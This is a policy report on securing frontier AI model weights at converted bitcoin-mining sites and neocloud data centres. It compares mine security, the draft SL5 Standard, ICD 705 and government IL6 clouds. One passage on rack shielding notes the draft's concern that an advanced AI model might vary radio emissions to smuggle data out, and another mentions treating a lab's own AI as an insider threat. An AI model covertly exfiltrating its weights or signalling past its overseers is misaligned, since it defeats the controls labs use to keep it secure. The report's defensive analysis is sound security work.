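When TeraWulf (2026) published its second-quarter results, chief executive Paul Prager said access to power was becoming "the defining constraint on AI infrastructure development". Prager has a financial interest in this claim because his company profits from sites that have power, but its own plans support it. In 2026, TeraWulf bought a site called Muskie in eastern Kentucky, where the local utility still has to build a substation. Even after speeding up the plan, TeraWulf (2026) does not expect the second 500 megawatts (MW) there until 2029.

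Converting a mine is much faster. Work at a mine in Denton, Texas, began in November 2024, according to *CoreWeave Denton TX*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres. The first 8 MW for AI came online seven months later, and the site had about 262 MW running by July 2026. A lab that asks for a year of extra security work loses much of the time saving that made such a site attractive.

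### Four sites, one true conversion

The table shows four sites that belong to companies with a background in bitcoin mining. The capacities cover power for computers but not for cooling.

| Site | Capacity | Site owner | Tenant | End user | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 262 MW running, 20 MW more planned | Core Scientific | CoreWeave | Probably OpenAI | Converted mining halls |
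| Lake Mariner, New York | 102 MW running, 336 MW under construction | TeraWulf | Fluidstack and Core42 | Probably Anthropic in Fluidstack's part | New buildings on a mining site |
| River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW, starting in 2027 | Hut 8 | Fluidstack | Anthropic | New buildings, not on a mining site |
| Justified, Kentucky | 401 MW, starting in late 2027 | TeraWulf | Anthropic | Anthropic | New buildings on old industrial land |

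Only Denton reuses mining halls. Epoch AI cites Texas building records that describe the conversion, and names OpenAI only as the likely user. More conversions may follow. Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW of AI capacity at the end of September (Core Scientific, 2026). MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that this capacity is spread over five campuses leased by CoreWeave, and that Core Scientific expects to stop mining altogether by the end of 2026.

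TeraWulf (2026) lists 60 MW for Core42 and 380 MW for Fluidstack at Lake Mariner. The three smallest or oldest buildings on its list add up to 60 MW and the other three to 378 MW, so the two tenants seem to have separate buildings on a shared campus. TeraWulf does not name the lab behind Fluidstack's lease, but SemiAnalysis reported that Fluidstack would install Anthropic's chips at TeraWulf sites.

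Hut 8 (2025) describes River Bend as a new campus and lists it separately from the company's mining sites. River Bend is often grouped with converted mines because Hut 8 owns it.

10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center* says Anthropic will train and run its models on Fluidstack's clusters at the site.

### What miners protect and what weights need

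A thief can sell a mining machine but gains nothing by copying its data, since miners normally keep the keys to their bitcoin elsewhere. An outage costs miners some income but doesn't ruin months of work. They therefore have good reasons to build cheaply, and many air-cooled mines are light sheds with fans and large air openings in the walls.

The site owners' announcements cover power and rent but not fences, guards or cameras. The middle column below is therefore a judgement based on what a mine needs, and a lab would have to inspect the site itself.

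| Feature | Enough for a typical mine | What a lab needs for its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | A light shell with openings for air | A solid shell that an intruder can't enter unnoticed |
| Distance to the fence | Room for transformers and noisy fans | Room to spot intruders and keep listening equipment away |
| Entry control | A gate and a locked door | Two barriers at SL3, and guards plus electronic control at every entrance at SL4 |
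| Guards | A small team or an outside alarm company | Hourly searches at SL3 and armed guards at SL5 |
| Cameras | A view of the yard and the equipment | A view of every entrance and cable route, with recordings the site owner can't delete |
| Substation | One shared connection | Protection against sabotage, and no route from the substation into the halls |
| Other tenants | Little reason for concern | Separate buildings, entrances and cable ducts |

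One advantage of old mining sites is space. TeraWulf's leases at Lake Mariner cover about 163 acres. A square plot of that size would be roughly 800 metres across, so a building in the middle would be about 400 metres from the fence. Distance weakens radio signals and gives guards more time to react to an intruder.

Remote sites also need more guards of their own, because the police may be far away. Hut 8 expects River Bend to create at least 75 permanent jobs. If one post takes five people to staff around the clock, 75 people could fill only 15 posts, including those for technicians and electricians, so Fluidstack would probably have to bring in more guards.

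Shared power is harder to fix. Core Scientific planned its Denton conversion around the city's gas-fired power station, the Denton Energy Center, which has its own staff and visitors. An attacker who damages a shared substation could also stop several tenants' work at once. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several secure areas share.

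### What the draft SL5 Standard asks of a building

The draft adapts its building rules from ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where classified intelligence is handled, and calls the secure areas Red Zones. Every system with a network path to the protected weights has to be in a Red Zone.

The last column of the table is a judgement about a hall that is already full of servers.

| Rule for a Red Zone | Can a site owner add it later? |
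|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling form one barrier without gaps, even where pipes and cables enter | Only with major building work |
| Every entrance and exit has interlocking doors, login checks and sensors that detect a second person | Yes, if there is space |
| Motion sensors and door alarms bring guards within 5 or 15 minutes | Yes |
| Shielding blocks stray radio signals, and special equipment cleans up the power supply | Only with major building work |
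| Racks in a Weight Enclave reduce radio signals by 100 decibels (dB) | Yes, but usually only when replacing the racks |
| Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the zone run through strong, alarmed conduits | Yes, with some digging |

With interlocking doors, the inner door opens only after the outer one has closed, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. The draft also bans cameras and microphones inside Red Zones, so guards would have to watch the entrances from outside and rely on motion sensors and escorts inside.

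How quickly guards must respond to an alarm depends on how the site stores protected material. They have 15 minutes if the material is locked in approved containers while the room is empty, and 5 minutes if it is in the open. A lab can't lock a running GPU in a safe, so a training hall would probably need the 5-minute response, which would rule out relying on a security company in the nearest town.

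A reduction of 100 dB cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The racks have to achieve this from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, a range that includes mobile phone frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues want to stop spies from reading these signals, and they also worry that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary them to send messages out.

Stealing terabytes of weights this way would be very hard, but even a very weak leak could expose a 32-byte encryption key. A lab with a limited budget should still put doors and guards first, because they stop many more attackers.

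The requirements may still change. The draft lets a lab use a smaller set of ICD 705 rules if it is worried about theft of weights and keys but not about sabotage or stolen research ideas. Whether racks need the full 100 dB is also unsettled. At Denton, the answer would affect about 2,000 racks if each used 130 kilowatts, roughly what a 72-GPU Blackwell rack draws.

### Why retrofitting is so expensive

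Much of the shielding has to go underneath the machines. Core Scientific is converting another building at Denton, with 27,678 square feet of floor, into a data hall. If that building were square and 20 feet high, its floor would make up 40% of the surface that needs shielding. Builders could cover the floor fairly easily before the servers are installed, but afterward they would have to move the servers first.

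Building records for the same project list $110 million of interior work from September 2026 to May 2027. Epoch AI expects the expansion to raise the site's total capital cost by about $800 million, most of it presumably for computing equipment. Even if security doubled the price of the interior work, the expansion would cost only about 14% more.

Waiting is much more expensive. Denton's seven working buildings and their equipment cost an estimated $9.9 billion, or about $24 million per building per month if spread evenly over five years. Closing one building for nine months would waste over $210 million, not including the cost of shielding. That is almost twice the price of the planned interior work.

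Government contractors' experience supports the same conclusion. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) warn that upgrading a room built to ICD 705 in a leased building may cost more than rebuilding it, and that tenants can't stay in it during the work. Government approval typically takes another 12 to 18 months. Self-certification under the draft SL5 Standard could save most of that time.

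Stolley and colleagues also report that the US government tightened ICD 705 in 2025, particularly its rules on radio shielding. Thiergart and colleagues cite versions from 2010 to 2020. A lab should agree with its builder on which version applies, or it may pay for a building that is already out of date.

Radio shielding can fail its tests even in a new building. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) advises owners to allow time for testing and repairs, and to coordinate the electrical, cooling, IT and security work early. Each new pipe or cable could let radio signals leak through the shielding, which is a particular problem for AI data centres because new generations of chips often need different power and cooling.

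A neocloud could instead build a shielded room inside the old hall, or put shielded modules next to it. Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* claims that builders can convert commercial modules to meet ICD 705, but only with extensive changes. Armag sells secure buildings, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. This approach might suit a small enclave for running a finished model, but a large training run would need many modules and a secure way to connect them.

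Miners, builders and maintenance crews may have had years to hide a device in a wall before the lab arrived. The best time to search for one is during the conversion, after the old equipment has gone and before the new walls go up.

### What a new building makes possible

A new building on an old mining site avoids most of these problems, but only if the lab makes its requests early. TeraWulf has changed buildings at Lake Mariner during construction to suit its tenants. According to MarketBeat's *TeraWulf Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), TeraWulf agreed to contribute about $150 million to Fluidstack's interior work in return for more than $300 million in extra rent over ten years. The announcement doesn't say any of this work was for security, but a lab could pay for shielding the same way.

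Late changes can also cause delays. TeraWulf's technology chief named electrical labour and design changes for the customer as the two biggest uncertainties in the schedule. In August, the company expected to deliver the first hall in its fourth building in late September, but by November it expected to deliver it in the fourth quarter.

Justified is probably the best opportunity among the four sites to build in security. TeraWulf plans to finish its three buildings there between late 2027 and mid-2028, just before the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Anthropic could ask for shielded floors, space for interlocking doors and separate cable routes now, and add the more expensive racks later. Anthropic would have to move quickly, because TeraWulf has already signed a construction contract. TeraWulf has not announced what security the design includes.

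### Who is responsible when three companies share a site?

At Denton, Core Scientific answers to CoreWeave, and CoreWeave answers to its customer. If that customer is OpenAI, OpenAI may have no direct right to make Core Scientific repair a fence. The site owner controls the outer fence, the building's structure and the substation, and decides who else may use the site. The neocloud usually controls the data halls, so the lab needs the right to check the parts of the site that each company controls.

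The lease can make this division less clear. Fluidstack's lease at River Bend is "triple net", which normally means the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and property tax. But Hut 8 and Fluidstack also expect to sign a separate agreement to run the data centre, so Hut 8's staff could do work that Fluidstack pays for and Anthropic depends on. Google guarantees Fluidstack's payments, which protects Hut 8's income but doesn't make Anthropic's weights more secure.

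Stolley and colleagues recommend that leases for secure rooms state who maintains them, who pays for upgrades and who is liable for a breach. They also advise tenants to get the landlord to approve future upgrades in advance, and to negotiate a right to leave if the landlord can't complete them. A direct agreement between the lab, the neocloud and the landlord would be safer than relying on the neocloud's lease, because the lab could then enforce these terms itself.

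CoreWeave's leases with Core Scientific run for 12 years, but a lab may want a cluster for much less time. The neocloud will hesitate to pay for shielding that its next customer may not need, and the site owner may demand its removal when the lease ends. The lab should expect to pay for most of the work upfront or sign a longer contract.

The three companies also need to agree on how to respond to an alarm. If the site owner's guard has to call a manager, who calls the neocloud, which calls the lab, the five minutes will be over before anyone decides what to do. The guards need standing permission to enter the area around the halls, and the alarm needs to reach the lab at the same time as it reaches them. Only people with the right clearance or an escort should go further in.

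Anthropic removes one company from this chain by leasing directly from TeraWulf at Justified. It can negotiate the walls, guards and alarms with the company that controls them. But it also has to run the data centre itself or hire a contractor, who may need much the same access as a neocloud.

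## What do government clouds for secret data show?

Private companies already run clouds that hold classified US government data, which is the best evidence that a commercial operator could protect a lab's model weights. The evidence is good for buildings, staff and separation from other customers, but much weaker for training, because there is no public record of a lab training a frontier model in one of these clouds.

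### From FedRAMP High to Top Secret

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest set of controls. FedRAMP covers only unclassified data. The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP with its own Impact Levels, the highest being IL5 and IL6.

The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets the rules for providers but covers data only up to the Secret level. The intelligence agencies approve clouds for Top Secret data under their own rules, so the last row of the table is less certain than the others.

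| Level | Data | Who may share the hardware | Provider's staff | Location | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The most sensitive unclassified data | Can include other customers | Background checks | US jurisdiction | Usually the internet |
| IL5 | Sensitive unclassified data, including some national security systems | Federal customers only | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | US jurisdiction | Private military links, though the internet may also reach the service |
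| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | Federal customers only | US citizens, normally with at least a Secret clearance | Buildings approved for classified work | Private links to SIPRNet, the military's Secret network |
| Top Secret | Data above Secret | National security users | Citizens with Top Secret clearances | Rooms built for classified intelligence | Separate classified networks |

IL6 requires a separate cloud with its own management plane. DISA expects this cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service. A neocloud would therefore have to build a second set of monitoring, installation and repair systems and run them with cleared staff, much as the draft SL5 Standard's air gap would require.

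The staffing rules cover more than technicians. The company needs a facility clearance, which involves a test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and its top managers need clearances too. At least five employees must pass the deeper investigation used for Top Secret clearances. Cleaners need a Secret-level investigation or an escort. Administrators who get only temporary, limited access may need only the ordinary investigation, while their supervisor needs the deeper one. A lab could likewise give its most thorough vetting to the people who approve access.

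Two other rules would work well in a lab's contract. If one company's software runs on a second company's servers in a third company's building, DISA's guide applies to all three, and the company with the government contract is responsible for the whole chain. Providers must also give six months' notice of a change of ownership, so customers have time to move their data.

A lab can't simply rent IL6 capacity for a commercial run. A provider may offer it only under a contract with a federal agency, and part of the Defense Department must sponsor the provider's application. Copying the staffing rules privately is also difficult, because US law generally forbids employers from reserving jobs for citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

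### How commercial companies came to run secret clouds

In 2013, Amazon Web Services (AWS) won a ten-year CIA contract worth up to $600 million, and it opened a Top Secret region the following year. Microsoft, Google and Oracle followed.

| Company | Start | Approval or opening | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | CIA contract in 2013 | Top Secret region in 2014; Secret region in 2017 | About a year for the first region |
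| Microsoft, Secret | Announcement in October 2017 | IL6 approval in late 2019 | About two years |
| Microsoft, Top Secret | Announcement in December 2020 | General availability in August 2021 | Eight months |
| Google | Announcement of an isolated cloud product in October 2021 | Secret and Top Secret approval in April 2024 | Two and a half years |
| Oracle | No clear public date | Top Secret approval in 2023 | Unknown |

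The times are only a rough guide for a neocloud. Most are measured from a public announcement, and Microsoft had already built its Top Secret region before announcing it. All four companies also had large government businesses or plenty of money before they began.

Nobody has published what it cost to build the regions. The CIA contract shows only the limit on what the government would pay AWS. The four companies also share a 2022 Defense Department contract worth up to $9 billion, but it covers services at several levels of classification, so it doesn't show the building cost either.

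An approval applies to a particular service, so a lab can't assume that everything a company sells is equally protected. Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers 2025* lists an AWS "Isolated Secret Region" at IL6 with the status "IATT", which normally means permission to test. AWS had been running a Secret region since 2017.

### Has anyone trained a frontier model in one?

The known cases involve finished models. In May 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. Bloomberg reported that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Anthropic announced models for classified environments in June 2025. Labs are therefore willing to put valuable weights in a secure facility that another company runs, at least when the government is the customer.

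These cases are weaker evidence about training, which is harder to secure and needs far more GPUs.

The providers don't publish how many GPUs their classified regions contain. AWS gave the best indication of future scale in November 2025, when it promised to invest up to $50 billion in AI and high-performance computing for the government. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across AWS's Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions, with construction starting in 2026.

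If all that power went to 72-GPU Blackwell racks that draw 130 kilowatts each, it could run about 720,000 GPUs. The real number in classified regions will be much lower, because AWS also needs power for cooling, other kinds of chips and unclassified work. But even a quarter as many GPUs would be enough for a frontier training cluster if AWS put them in one place.

Government supercomputers provide better evidence about running many chips in a secret environment. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,544 AMD accelerators and does classified nuclear weapons work. That is nearly three times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3, but less than half as many as in a 100,000-GPU cluster. A private contractor manages the laboratory, but the government owns the machine, so El Capitan is stronger evidence for Nevo's proposal for government-owned training sites than for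 renting from a neocloud.

### Could a neocloud find enough cleared staff?

A neocloud could probably staff one large cluster with cleared people. The earlier estimate for 100,000 GPUs was a repair crew of about 20. If the site also needs ten kinds of specialist, such as network and storage engineers, with one of each present at all hours, that adds 50 people at five per position. The total is about 70, not counting guards and managers.

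Staffing every cluster this way would be much harder. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs needs about 180 megawatts for its racks, so CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts of active power is equivalent to roughly nine such clusters. Those nine would need about 630 cleared people. CoreWeave had 1,967 US employees at the end of 2025, many of them in jobs unrelated to running clusters.

The location rules also exclude some capacity. CoreWeave reports that more than 1.3 of its 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power are outside the US, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. It normally couldn't use those sites for IL5 or IL6.

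The lab's own staff may be a bigger problem than the neocloud's. If the government classified the weights, every researcher with access would need a clearance. Clearances normally require citizenship, and frontier labs employ many foreign researchers. A lab that copied IL6's building and network rules without classifying the weights could keep those researchers, but it would have to rely on private vetting.

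### The Microsoft engineers in China

Strict rules on who may use a system don't help much if the authorised person just types someone else's commands. DISA's guide bars foreign persons from accessing IL5 systems and their data. But ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department systems for nearly a decade, including some at IL4 and IL5, by giving commands to authorised people to enter.

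One contractor had a team of about 50 American escorts, who entered the engineers' commands in hundreds of these sessions a month. The escorts often couldn't judge the commands they were entering. ProPublica didn't report that anyone had stolen data this way.

In August, after Microsoft had ended the practice, ProPublica reported that the company had given the department a security plan that mentioned escorts but not that they were supervising people in China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit and a separate investigation.

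In September 2025, the department banned cloud contractors from using staff in China on its systems and required escorts to have the technical skill for their work. Congress passed a broader law in December prohibiting direct or indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These changes came after the January 2025 version of DISA's guide, so a neocloud applying now faces stricter rules than that version describes.

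The case in ProPublica's report is relevant to a lab that plans to approve every management session on its cluster. The lab's approvers need to understand firmware and network commands well enough to reject a dangerous one, and the contract should require the provider to disclose the location of every engineer who writes those commands. The case is not evidence that IL6 staffing rules failed, because the systems involved held unclassified data.

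### Do government customers check their providers?

Customers of a government-approved cloud still have to secure part of the system themselves. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) makes a customer that rents basic infrastructure responsible for the operating systems, applications and network security devices. A written agreement has to divide the duties between the customer and the provider. A lab that rents bare-metal servers has a similar division of work with its provider and would need a similar agreement.

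Many agencies don't do their part consistently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed eight cloud systems at the State Department, the Department of Transportation, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined three practices.

| Practice | Systems where the agency fully did it |
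|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring, including reviewing the provider's security reports | 3 of 8 |
| Planning for incidents and recovery | 3 of 8 |
| Agreements that define, measure and enforce the provider's performance | 5 of 8 |

Only the Department of Transportation did everything GAO checked for both of its systems. Veterans Affairs required its staff to collect audit logs from every cloud system but couldn't show that they had done so for either system GAO examined. The State Department couldn't show that it had reviewed one provider's monitoring reports, even though the department's own alert had exposed the Storm-0558 intrusion three years earlier.

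GAO made 12 recommendations to three of the agencies. The review's sample doesn't represent the whole government and includes no Defense Department systems. GAO also rated agencies on the evidence they provided, so some may have done work they couldn't document. The review is still a useful warning for labs, because a right to receive a neocloud's logs does little for security unless someone reads them.

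Approval can also be weak evidence of security. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a major Microsoft cloud product although its reviewers couldn't vouch for the product's security. For years, Microsoft had failed to fully explain how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. A lab should therefore ask a neocloud for the assessment behind a certificate, particularly the parts on traffic between servers.

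### Where the neoclouds stand

CoreWeave has the clearest plans for government work of any neocloud, but it doesn't appear to have a FedRAMP authorisation yet. In October 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced that it would pursue FedRAMP and other authorisations through a new business, CoreWeave Federal. An undated job advertisement, CoreWeave's *Federal Compliance, Security Technical Program Manager*, describes the team responsible for this as newly established. CoreWeave's website advertises the federal service as "aligning to the highest standards", a weaker claim than holding an authorisation.

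In July 2026, CoreWeave also announced a partnership with Leidos, a large defence contractor. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run CoreWeave's platform in data centres accredited for classified intelligence. CoreWeave will leave accreditation, secure design and cyber operations to Leidos, a specialist in this work.

Leidos and CoreWeave's planned service includes model training, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*. The companies haven't said when it will open or how many GPUs it will have. If they build a large cluster, it will be the closest test yet of whether a neocloud can train models at a high security level. But the customers will be defence and intelligence agencies, and a lab might not be able to use the site for its own models.

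Other neoclouds seem to be further behind. A 2026 buyer's guide from Spheron claims that no neocloud or specialist GPU cloud holds an active FedRAMP authorisation. Spheron rents out GPUs itself, so a lab should check the claim against FedRAMP's list. Some neoclouds may be doing classified work that they can't advertise.

A faster approval process may eventually help them. The government launched FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 to automate much of the assessment and cut approval times by up to half. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full process at Class C, the class closest to the old Moderate level. Perplexity is a CoreWeave customer, but its certification doesn't show that CoreWeave's cloud is approved.

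Class D, which corresponds to the old High level, had no certifications through the new process when Will wrote in November 2026. According to the timetable in GAO's review, trials at the High level begin in the last quarter of 2026 and end by March 2027. A neocloud that wants to reach the High level sooner probably has to use the older, slower process.

### Where does IL6 belong on RAND's scale?

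Impact Levels don't convert exactly to RAND levels, because an Impact Level describes how sensitive the data is and a RAND level describes which attackers the defences should stop. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of draft controls, uses IL6 as "a starting point" for SL5. IL6 combines FedRAMP High with the Defense Department's additions, the government's rules for national security systems and further controls for classified data. The catalogue changes this selection of controls and adds new ones. It also has optional sets of controls for labs that regard their own AI as an insider threat or distrust their construction firms.

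The comparison below shows why IL6 doesn't fit neatly at any one level.

| Issue | IL6 | RAND's levels and the draft SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hardware | Federal customers may share machines if software keeps them apart | SL3 bans machines shared with other organisations |
| Staff | Citizens with government clearances | The draft relies on private vetting, escorts and two-person rules |
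| Network | A closed cloud linked to a Secret network with many users | SL5 requires an air gap, with stricter enclaves inside it |
| Outbound data | Controls at the boundary, but no cap based on the size of a model | The draft requires a hardware limit around the weights |
| Chips | Close copies of commercial systems are acceptable | The draft wants accelerators that protect their memory from the server |
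| Training data | No rules specifically for poisoned training data | The draft requires labs to isolate and screen outside data |

IL6's staff vetting is probably stronger than anything a lab could arrange privately. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting system as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. But IL6 is weaker than SL3 on shared hardware. A lab with an IL6-style cloud to itself would avoid that weakness and might get close to SL4, but it would still need audited hardware, limits on outbound data and a solution to RAND's ban on third parties.

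SL5 is further away because RAND wants its protection to match what the government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and IL6 only covers data up to Secret. A Top Secret region would be a better starting point because it normally uses rooms built to ICD 705, but it wouldn't automatically have the draft's chip protections or cap on outbound data.

Classified networks also lose data to cleared insiders. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet and other systems and gave them to WikiLeaks. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The earlier 4 TB example model would fill about 5,700 of the rewritable CDs Manning used, but it would fit on one modern drive. A lab that adopted IL6 controls would therefore still have to keep removable storage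 away from the servers.
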